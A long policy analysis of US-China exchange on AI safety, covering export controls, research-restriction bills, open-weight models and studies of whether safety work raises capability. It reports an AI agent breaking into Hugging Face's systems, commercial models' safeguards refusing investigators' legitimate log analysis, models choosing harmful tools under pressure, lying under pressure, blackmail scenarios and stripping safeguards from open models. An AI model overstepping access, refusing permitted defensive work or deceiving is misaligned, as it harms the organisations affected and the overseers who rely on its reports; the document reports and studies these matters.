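McGuire wants a long lead mainly because regulation takes time. "You actually want to have a really big lead over China," he said in an interview with Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*. Rules for powerful models are hard to write, and a bad one can slow American companies down. If China were close behind, Washington would have to choose between hasty rules and losing its lead. McGuire made this argument after a sudden government restriction led Anthropic to take its newest public model offline days after release.

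This is a good reason to value a lead but a weaker reason to refuse all safety exchange. McGuire was calling for export controls and complained that loopholes still let China obtain the chips used to build models. A test for dangerous behaviour would have to help a Chinese laboratory a great deal to matter as much as those chips.

A lead also only postpones the danger. McGuire expects other countries to build models as capable as Mythos "very soon" and worries that they will use them against the United States. When a Chinese laboratory reaches that level, Americans' safety will depend partly on how well the laboratory can control its model. Withholding a method is therefore easiest to justify when the method would speed up Chinese development considerably but do little to help Chinese laboratories control their models.

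### Talks and export controls

Long talks can favour the side that prefers the status quo. Kimmel describes a "vocal camp" of sceptics who think that China has reason to concede very little in direct talks and that long negotiations delay changes it dislikes. New chip controls are one example of such a change.

The November 2026 American rule against remote use of advanced chips gives these sceptics some evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent had pushed for action for months, but Trump's courtship of Xi and advisers who opposed a trade war with Beijing slowed the process. The delay gave China more time to obtain American computing power "through the back door". The rule came a few hours before Bessent and Trump left for Asia.

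But the delay came from Trump's wider wish for good relations with Xi, and cancelling the AI talks alone might not have ended it. Bessent was also responsible for both the talks and much of the pressure for tighter controls. The head of the chip maker Nvidia had already resigned in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy when MacCarthy (2026) wrote *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, a week before the Shenzhen summit. MacCarthy expected Washington to tighten chip controls without ending the dialogue.

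MacCarthy also thinks the controls are worth less than their defenders suppose, because they encourage China to make its own chips. If so, the United States would lose little by trading them away. But La Nación reports that Chinese companies are more worried about access to advanced chips than their government's official position suggests, so China may still have a reason to bargain for that access.

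Beijing has also set conditions for the talks. In August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, said that the United States must first prove its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also wanted all participants to jointly draw the line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

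Supporters of the separation proposal want a similar distinction, but they would let each country decide for itself what to withhold. If the two countries had to agree on what to withhold, China could argue that chip controls were mere competition and ask the United States to drop them. Kimmel proposes leaving export controls to the economic talks, where the two governments already discuss them. American negotiators would still have to refuse when Chinese negotiators raised the subject.

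### The request for Mythos

Sceptics can also point to a case in which someone used a safety meeting to ask for a model. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Project Glasswing began in April 2026 by giving a limited version of Mythos to organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, but admitted no Chinese institution.

Anthropic refused the Chinese think tank's request for access that same month. A representative of the think tank had approached the company's staff unofficially in Singapore, outside the formal sessions of a Carnegie Endowment meeting. La Nación reports that the request still alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, some of whom saw it as a sign that Beijing would try every possible route to the model. American officials thought it almost certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed the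 message. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy said he was not familiar with the exchange.

The episode shows that a Track 2 dialogue can attract requests for capabilities, but Anthropic provided none. Matt Sheehan, who organised the meeting, declined to discuss the request and said that American and Chinese experts must keep talking about AI's risks.

Chinese officials say they need models like Mythos to find flaws in their own critical infrastructure. Glasswing helps them a little even without access to the model. Mythos found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, an open-source media library, and Chinese users can install the repaired version. But Glasswing doesn't help with flaws in software that only Chinese institutions use.

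Some American officials had a further reason to keep China behind. They hoped that continued delays in China's access to advanced chips would let American intelligence agencies use the new model to enter sensitive Chinese networks, according to former officials cited by La Nación. By August, officials in Beijing feared that models like Mythos could become offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Access to Mythos was therefore partly a question of espionage for both governments. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep Chinese access out of the safety talks, partly because it is, in Paul Triolo's words, "politically radioactive" in the United States.

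### Promises that neither side could enforce

During Xi's state visit to the United States in 2015, each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for other purposes, so to prove a breach, one government had to show both that the other had stolen something and why. Kimmel calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable", because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

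A promise to use a shared safety method only on civilian models would also be hard to verify. American officials would have to know how Chinese military laboratories were using the method, and those laboratories would have strong reasons to hide this.

Even a promise that seems clear can mean different things in Washington and Beijing. When Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, Americans might have thought he meant protecting users. Kimmel notes that such words can also refer to protecting Chinese technology and national security from foreign threats.

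Agreed channels can fail too. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The former negotiators in Kimmel's poll had worked through years of such disappointments, which may explain their low expectations of talks. But doubting that talks would achieve much is different from believing that safety exchange would give China too much.

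Exchanging safety work depends less on promises than the 2015 agreement did. If China shared a test for dangerous behaviour, American engineers could run it to see whether it worked, though they couldn't tell what China had held back. The United States could assume that the Chinese armed forces would get anything it shared, and share only what it could accept them having. That rule would exclude some useful methods, but nobody would have to enforce a promise.

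Former officials add that the United States learns from the talks even when China promises nothing. Jeannette Chu, who was senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. According to Chow, she asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her experience in export controls suggests that support for talks isn't limited to people who are soft on China.

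If Chinese officials think the Americans are looking for vulnerabilities to exploit, they will probably reveal less about their safety problems. The United States would gain most from learning how Chinese laboratories test and control their models, a subject both countries have some reason to discuss openly.

### Bills and funding rules

Senator Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would make most of the exchange described so far illegal. He introduced it in January 2025, after a low-cost model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused American technology shares to fall. The bill would forbid Americans to conduct AI research in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory or company, or to transfer "information relating to research" on AI to or from China. It has no exception for safety.

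Under the bill, a professor would break the law by emailing a new method for controlling models to a colleague at a Chinese university, or by receiving one from that colleague. An individual could face a fine of up to $1 million, and a company or university up to $100 million. Violators would also lose their federal grants and contracts. The bill would also ban trade in AI technology with China and restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies.

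The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 321 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it there in July 2026. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act was narrower. Its text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), would have denied federal research grants to university scientists who had ties to a "hostile foreign entity", or whose collaborators did. These entities included institutions on a dozen American government lists and others that support military, surveillance or similar work. Ties from the previous five years could have counted, though agencies could have granted waivers for national security. For five years after a grant ended, recipients would have needed written permission to share unpublished results from it with these entities. They could still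 have shared published results, so this part of the Act roughly followed the line that Guest and Williams draw.

In a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Tim Walberg supported the Act as a response to "dangerous research partnerships masquerading as purely 'academic'". The House included it in its annual defence bill in September 2025, but Congress removed it from the final version that December. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) welcomed the removal. The group had warned that the Act did not clearly define "affiliation", and that arbitrary enforcement could frighten scientists of Chinese descent away from legitimate work. Two publishers' associations, STM and AAP (2025), argued that the Act would reduce the American leadership in research that it was meant to protect.

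Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks tried again on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing. Their Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act would bar federal research money from funding collaboration with people and institutions on government blacklists. Collaboration would include co-authorship, data sharing and staff exchanges. Agencies could make exceptions for national security and for critical scientific or public health interests, so a safety project might qualify. According to the Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar later praised similar rules that the National Science Foundation was preparing and urged Congress to pass the bill.

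Congress has already barred the Pentagon from funding university research done with academic institutions on a list of foreign organisations of concern. The list has 130 entries, mostly Chinese, and in July 2026 the Pentagon added prominent civilian universities, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). In August the Pentagon told American universities to audit their foreign partnerships or risk losing federal research money. The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence.

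The audits of 30 universities led to more than 80 actions to end partnerships or other ties, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States* reports. Some of these actions were precautionary and involved institutions not on the list. Universities that depend on federal money may therefore also avoid permitted safety work with Chinese partners, even if Congress never passes Hawley's bill.

Not everyone in Congress supports these restrictions. In September 2026, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led 26 Democrats in urging AI diplomacy with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Walkinshaw wants the dialogue to continue in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

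## The case for sharing more, including model weights

Two groups think the separation proposal would share too little. Advocates of open research want developers to publish model weights, and often training data as well, so that anyone can check how safe a model is. Chinese officials and scholars object to the withholding itself, saying that Washington uses safety and security as reasons to hold China back and that countries should pursue safety and development together.

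The case for open research conflicts with any plan to keep model weights from a rival, because a laboratory that publishes its weights gives them to everyone, including Chinese laboratories. Most advocates of open research are not arguing for cooperation with China in particular.

### Checking a developer's claims

Suppose a laboratory says its new model will not help anyone attack a power grid. Outsiders who can only send it prompts can count how often it refuses, but they can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. If they had the weights, they could train the model to stop refusing and see whether it gave dangerous answers.

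*Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), argues that trust comes from "allowing independent researchers to examine the evidence", not from a developer's assurances. Ai2 publishes the weights of its Olmo models along with their training data, code and checkpoints (copies saved during training). Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used these materials to study demographic bias in clinical uses of AI. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that a model can appear to improve because its training data contained paraphrased test questions. This matters for safety too, because a developer could overstate a model's good behaviour in the same way.

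The final weights alone would not have been enough for the Arb Research study. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, a director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, complains more generally that people who download a model's weights can run it but can't see what its developer trained it on. He calls this "open distribution" and says such a model isn't open.

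Researchers thus need different access for different questions:

| Question about a model | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|
| How often does it give dangerous or biased answers? | Permission to send it questions |
| What happens inside it when it produces an answer? | The weights, or supervised access to its internal values |
| How dangerous could further training make it? | The weights, or permission to train a copy under supervision |
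| Had it already seen the test questions? | The training data, and ideally the checkpoints |
| Can anyone else reproduce it? | The data, the code and a lot of computing power |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They confirm that some research on alignment and on models' internal workings requires direct access to a model's parameters. But a developer could provide that access without releasing the weights publicly, by letting outside researchers study them on its own computers under supervision.

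The main weakness of supervised access is that the developer chooses who gets it. After one of its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would help assess how its models had behaved. A critic OpenAI had not invited could not repeat their work. Open weights take that choice away from the developer. They also let more people look for flaws, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as a benefit.

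Developers might give scientists much of what they need by publishing good models while withholding their best. The Olmo studies, for example, did not need the world's strongest model. Landay would find this inadequate, because researchers also need to test new designs at the scale where new behaviour appears. Still, DeepSeek's release of R1 let outsiders study the safety of a model close to the frontier. The scientific case is therefore strong for some capable open models but weaker for publishing every frontier model, especially where supervised study could answer the same question.

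### Defenders who need their own copy

OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, the largest Western platform for distributing open models. Hugging Face's engineers had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agent. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the logs to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

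The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on their own computers. With AI analysis, they did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company. Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret."

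The engineers were stopped, though, because the model refused to help, not because its weights were secret. Anthropic could have kept its weights private and still given verified investigators a version with fewer safeguards. That would have prevented the refusals, although Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face said that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

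American companies have made the same case to policymakers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published in July, argues that attackers will use advanced AI and that defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate their attacks. More than 200 organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The letter also suggests that AI may be safer if more people can test models and fix their weaknesses.

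Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos, many more defenders could have used them, but attackers could have used them the same day. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) warned that the backlash against open models after the Mythos announcement could itself weaken cybersecurity. He thought critics were basing a simple, broad policy on too many unknowns.

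Which approach protects more people depends on how quickly each side can act. A head start helps most when a few organisations can repair software that everyone uses. It helps less when a hospital or a Chinese utility has its own software and may need a model it can run itself.

### What publishers gain

The open letter argues that the United States will lead in AI by spreading it through factories, hospitals and small businesses, and that cheap, adaptable open models help it do so. Ai2 adds that American researchers increasingly rely on open models from abroad, and that strong American ones would support research at home and extend the reach of American science.

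Landay argues that nearly every major advance in the design of modern AI, including the transformer behind today's language models, came from research that other laboratories could examine and build on. In an interview with Turing Post, Lambert called open models "the engine for the next ten years of AI research", though he did not expect them to catch up with closed ones.

Landay's history supports publishing ideas more than publishing weights. Other laboratories could build transformers because they had read how the design worked, and they didn't need a finished model. Everyone benefited, including China. Landay accepts this, saying that if models were truly open it would matter less "whose flag is on the release". But it will matter a great deal to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, because publication could improve Chinese AI as much as it improves American AI, or more.

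Many of the letter's signers also have a commercial interest, since they sell chips, cloud services or software that become more valuable as open models spread. This doesn't make their argument wrong, but the letter doesn't measure how much the United States or its rivals would gain.

### Chinese objections to withholding

Xi Jinping treats openness and safety as parts of one programme. In July, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. In the same passage, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He said China's approach would let AI advance "with both speed and stability".

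Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an "international public good". On that view, a country that shares safety methods but not capabilities is withholding much of what others are entitled to.

Chinese ministries have been blunter, usually in response to American accusations about distillation. In April 2026, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry urged the United States to "stop technological coercion" and do more for scientific cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In July, American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from Moonshot AI. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called this "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models themselves (*Ministry of Commerce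 Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

The ministry rejected the accusation and defended distillation as common practice. Those claims are compatible, but its statement included no evidence about how Moonshot had trained its model. In September, the ministry accused Washington of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry" and threatened countermeasures if Washington suppressed Chinese companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation", according to the Associated Press (2026).

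Xiao Qian (2026), in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, says that Washington's concern has shifted from ethical risks and harmful algorithms to strategic competition, though it still uses the language of safety. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, fears that "security narratives" will become "tools of exclusion", and that developing countries will have to accept the rules of the few firms that control advanced AI.

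In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University similarly warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers.

In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, published *The Great Changes in the World*, an essay that described relations between China and the United States as a "strategic stalemate" and called for a stable framework for coexistence. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, the essay presents AI as a source of both development and danger, and says that only these two countries have the resources to lead the world towards effective rules.

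Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, makes more detailed proposals in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 雙方為何需建立安全紅線？*, an essay on why the United States and China need safety red lines. Li wants the two countries to notify each other of major incidents and rehearse together for extreme risks. Li also wants them to cooperate on development, for example by helping poorer countries obtain computing power and train specialists. Li accepts that the two countries will compete, but says they should do so by innovating rather than by cutting off each other's supplies.

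These critics are partly right about American motives. Supporters of the separation proposal say openly that they want to preserve the American lead, and Bessent has said that the United States would probably not be holding the talks if China were ahead. But a policy can hold China back and also reduce a real danger, so the fact that a restriction helps American companies does not show that the danger is invented.

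The evidence is mixed on the claim that safety and development cannot be divided. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in early September, but before the end of the month Beijing had agreed in writing to an AI dialogue and an incident channel, so restrictions on capabilities did not prevent talks about safety.

They may still make the talks less useful. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, says that the main obstacles are political, not technical, and asks governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. She also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda. For AI malfunctions, she suggests much the same technical exchanges as she did in May, and adds testing before release. Sheehan could accept nearly all of that list, which does not include access to American weights. Xiao therefore disagrees with supporters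 of the separation proposal more about what the two governments do to each other outside the meeting than about what experts should exchange.

Kyle Chan of Brookings has proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides could then begin without first settling whether American restrictions are fair.

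### Whether China gives the access it asks for

Chinese companies share weights more freely than the leading American ones. American testers can download and examine DeepSeek's models, as CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has done. Chinese testers cannot do the same with Mythos, so Chinese complaints about reciprocity have some force on this point.

China is less open in other respects. Landay says Chinese and American developers rarely publish the data and code outsiders would need to check how they built a model. Chinese authorities also block Hugging Face's website, although Chinese companies account for 41 percent of the models users download from it. Jude Blanchette, an American specialist on China, says Beijing is limiting the outflow of AI talent and technology while Washington imposes its own limits, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *五年后人们或不再讨论美中对抗 智能体可能取而代之*.

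Xiao reports that American and Chinese researchers also have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some fear a technical discussion could make later travel or academic exchange harder. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. This would be an inexpensive way to share more, but it would work only if both governments promised not to punish people for attending.

Xiao also cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence for international cooperation, writing that a Chinese model helped contain OpenAI's agent. But Hugging Face says its engineers used the model to reconstruct the attack. They ran it on their own computers, so they needed nothing from Z.AI beyond the published weights. The episode shows that open weights can help foreigners without any diplomacy, but it is little evidence of whether Chinese and American institutions would help each other in an emergency.

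### Governing open-weight models together

In June 2026, Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards, proposed in The Wire China that the United States and China cooperate on managing the risks of open-weight models. They argue that open models suit rivals who distrust each other, because anyone can download the weights and check whether a model meets a standard. With such models, they write, "no blind trust or specialized infrastructure between countries is needed".

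They also see a shared interest, because both governments promote open models and a disaster caused by one model could turn the public in both countries against all of them. China has already begun to act on its own. Its Cyberspace Administration has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-affiliated think tank has tested 15 Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks.

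Loke and Casper propose starting with a working group of technical and policy experts, advised by leading developers, that would meet regularly to compare concerns and good practices. If it went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open models and help resolve misunderstandings. Later it might agree on red lines for both open and closed models.

Such a group could discuss the many risks of open models. Tse and colleagues explain that users can remove an open model's safeguards, or weaken them by accident while training the model on harmless data. Applications that depend on the same model inherit the same flaws, and the developer cannot force anyone to install a fix or recall the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the management of these risks an "area of mutual interest", because open models cross borders and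 no single developer controls them.

Several proposals would have developers decide case by case how openly to release each model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends several levels of openness, assigned according to how safe the developer has shown the model to be. Tse and colleagues would apply precautions to open models at a lower level of dangerous capability than to closed ones, because an open model's developer cannot monitor users or cut off their access. They limit their framework to models near the frontier so that ordinary open releases would not face the same burden.

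A developer can also estimate what a hostile user might do with a model. Before releasing its Inkling models, the American company Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test them, and it trained the models further to bring out their most dangerous capabilities. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the release was unlikely to add much risk beyond that of existing open models.

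If both countries required a test of this kind, each could check the other's results. American testers could download a new Chinese model, repeat the retraining and compare their results with the developer's report. They would not need to visit a Chinese laboratory or see anything the developer had not published.

But the testers would check a model only after its release. If they found that it could help someone make a biological weapon, nobody could withdraw the copies already in circulation. The method also fails for models that developers keep private. A Chinese company could respond to a strict standard by keeping its strongest models private, and American testers would then know less about them than they do now.

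The proposal partly conflicts with MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to keep restrictions on open models out of the talks. A working group that compared ways of making open models safer would follow that advice, but red lines that barred some releases would not. Loke and Casper acknowledge that Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they weaken the effect of American chip controls, and that either government might be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

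Some of the exchange that Loke and Casper want is already happening outside government. Casper gave feedback on the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. Concordia AI and FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, also held a workshop in Shanghai on governing open models. Neither exchange required an American laboratory to release its strongest model.

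## Does safety research also make models more capable?

RAND would exclude most technical safety work from an exchange with China because that work can also make models more capable. Sheehan would share a method if it improved safety much more than capability. The effect on capability varies by method, and researchers have measured only parts of it.

### How safety work makes models stronger

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of a safety method that directly improves a model. A newly trained language model can continue a text but often fails to do what a user wants. To fix this, a developer asks people to compare the model's answers, trains a second model to predict which answers they will prefer, and adjusts the first model until the second scores its answers highly. People prefer answers that are correct and useful as well as harmless, so the same training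 makes the model both safer and more capable. RAND warns that this training can also instil any values.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on an open-weight Chinese model, describes a training procedure that depends little on what the model is being trained to do. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and each answer received a reward. To score an answer, the engineers subtracted the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then made answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. For instance, if two of four answers received a reward of 1 and the other two received 0, the average and the standard deviation would both be 0.5, so the good answers would score +1 and the bad ones −1.

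The rewards in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning could come from a rule that checked a mathematical result, from software tests, or from a reward model trained on preferences. DeepSeek found that this training brought its language model closer to human preferences and also raised its benchmark scores, especially where the language model had few worked examples to imitate.

A rival can also reuse a safety technique to make its models more capable. Anthropic published constitutional AI in 2022 as a way to make models less harmful. A model judges answers against a written list of principles, and its judgements replace human ratings of harmfulness in training. DeepSeek applied the approach to tasks where no simple rule can check the answer. It had DeepSeek-V3 vote on answers and used the votes as rewards. DeepSeek reported that this significantly improved the model's results in subjective evaluations.

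An American safety method thus helped a Chinese laboratory build a better product. Anthropic had published the method, so DeepSeek could use it without any exchange. The size of the gain is unknown, since the technical report doesn't compare the model with a version trained without the method. RAND's example of a hacking test reused for training is a similar case.

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, can raise capability by giving designers ideas. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, small mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that came after it will come next again. If an article has already mentioned "Project Glasswing", an induction head helps the model write "Glasswing" after the next "Project".

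Later that year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) introduced H3, a design partly inspired by this finding. Most language models use attention, which compares every word in a text with the others, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead carry forward a running summary, which takes much less computation on long texts, but they were worse at language. To find out why, H3's designers tested small models on two exercises, one of which imitated the work of an induction head. On that exercise, attention scored 100 percent, while two earlier state space designs scored 35.6 and 6.8 percent. H3, built to close this gap, scored 100 percent and also did better than its predecessors on real language.

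*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on an AI safety forum, presents H3 as a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. It adds that the paper on a successor design, Hyena, also credited research into the inner workings of transformers. Commenters replied that, as far as they knew, no advance of this kind had reached the strongest models of the time, though one conceded that a single success could still have a very large effect.

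The H3 case supports RAND's concern about Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips, because a design that handles long texts with less computation is most useful to them. It also shows why interpretability research is hard to screen before sharing. The induction-head research described existing models and proposed no new design, and other researchers saw a use for it only afterwards.

### The safetywashing study

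These cases show that the overlap exists but not how common it is. Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first broad attempt to measure it in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models, so they used it as a general capability score.

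Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They counted anything below 0.4 as low. The ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

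| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising strong models) | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| ANLI | Copes with language puzzles chosen to fool earlier models | 0.815 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Holds conversations of the kind people prefer | 0.787 |
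| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions (also used in supervision research) | 0.777 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.285 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.284 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 |
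| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Avoids seeking power in text-based games | −0.461 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's opinion | −0.668 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. They also correlated with the computing power used in training, so a company could raise its scores by building a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The negative correlations describe problems that get worse as models improve. Stronger models flattered their users more and knew more about weapons.

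The formula used to measure a property can determine whether that property appears to track capability. Suppose one model assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer and gets 60 percent right, while another assigns 100 percent confidence and gets 90 percent right. The first model's confidence matches its accuracy, while the second is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to a term that shrinks as accuracy nears 100 percent. The first model scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the second scores 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better score because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.955, but a measure of the confidence gap alone correlated at 0.201.

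They also found that plausible arguments did not reliably predict which safety tests correlate with capability. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both measure whether a model withstands attempts to fool it, but only ANLI scores correlated closely with capability. This is a reason to be cautious about ratings based on reasoning alone, such as those Bucknall and colleagues gave to areas of cooperation.

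The study's correlations aren't enough to decide what to share. A high correlation means that stronger models do better on a safety test, but a method that raises the test score won't necessarily make a model stronger. For example, a developer might teach a model the moral norms in ETHICS without improving its mathematics. To measure a method's side effect on capabilities, a laboratory would have to test the same model's safety and general ability before and after applying the method.

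The correlations are more useful for predicting what Chinese laboratories will achieve without help. If stronger models avoid misconceptions anyway, an American method for avoiding them would add little to the safety of future Chinese models. Sharing could do more good on problems that greater capability doesn't solve or makes worse. Power-seeking is one such problem, which supports Guest and Williams's proposal to share work on power aversion. Guest and Williams also suggest anomaly detection, which Ren and colleagues did not test because it had no well-established benchmark.

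### What later studies found

Research since 2024 has mostly confirmed that models can become more capable without behaving more safely. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy, meaning whether a model's answers are correct when it is not under pressure to lie, from honesty, meaning whether it keeps to those answers under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.873) but less honest (−0.599).

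In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove differences in ability from their test. They gave each model a safe tool and a harmful tool that could do the same job, and warned it against the harmful one. The safe tool then returned errors while the researchers applied pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79 percent of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 15.8 percent of cases, and in 59.3 percent when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name. The researchers concluded that a model's general capability had little to do with its tendency to choose harmful actions.

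Models' defences against deliberate misuse also vary for reasons other than capability. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute's testers needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. The institute attributed such differences mainly to how much effort developers put into defences.

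In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They compared capability, measured by the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA, with success at practical tasks and with two kinds of safe behaviour. They later repeated the safety comparisons on a larger group of models.

| Behaviour | Correlation with capability, first group | Larger group (40 or 41 models) |
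|---|---|---|
| Completing practical tasks | 0.60 | Not tested |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Neither kind of safe behaviour was consistently related to capability. The differences between the two groups could be due to chance, so they don't show that the relationship has changed. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on their developer. This fits the UK institute's explanation but doesn't prove that the developers' safety work caused the differences in safety.

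Their results also give reason for caution about small samples. In one of their tests, a model judges whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. The ability to recognise safe records correlated with MMLU scores at 0.85 across nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. Ren and colleagues had only 26 chat models, so their mid-range coefficients deserve less weight than their very high or very low ones.

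Resistance to jailbreaks may be getting harder to separate from capability. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), forty people attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. The model was clearly least resistant to attack at the lowest level. If developers defend models by having them reason for longer, a technique that improves this reasoning could also help models write code or solve scientific problems. A separate program that blocks dangerous answers would be much less likely to improve those abilities.

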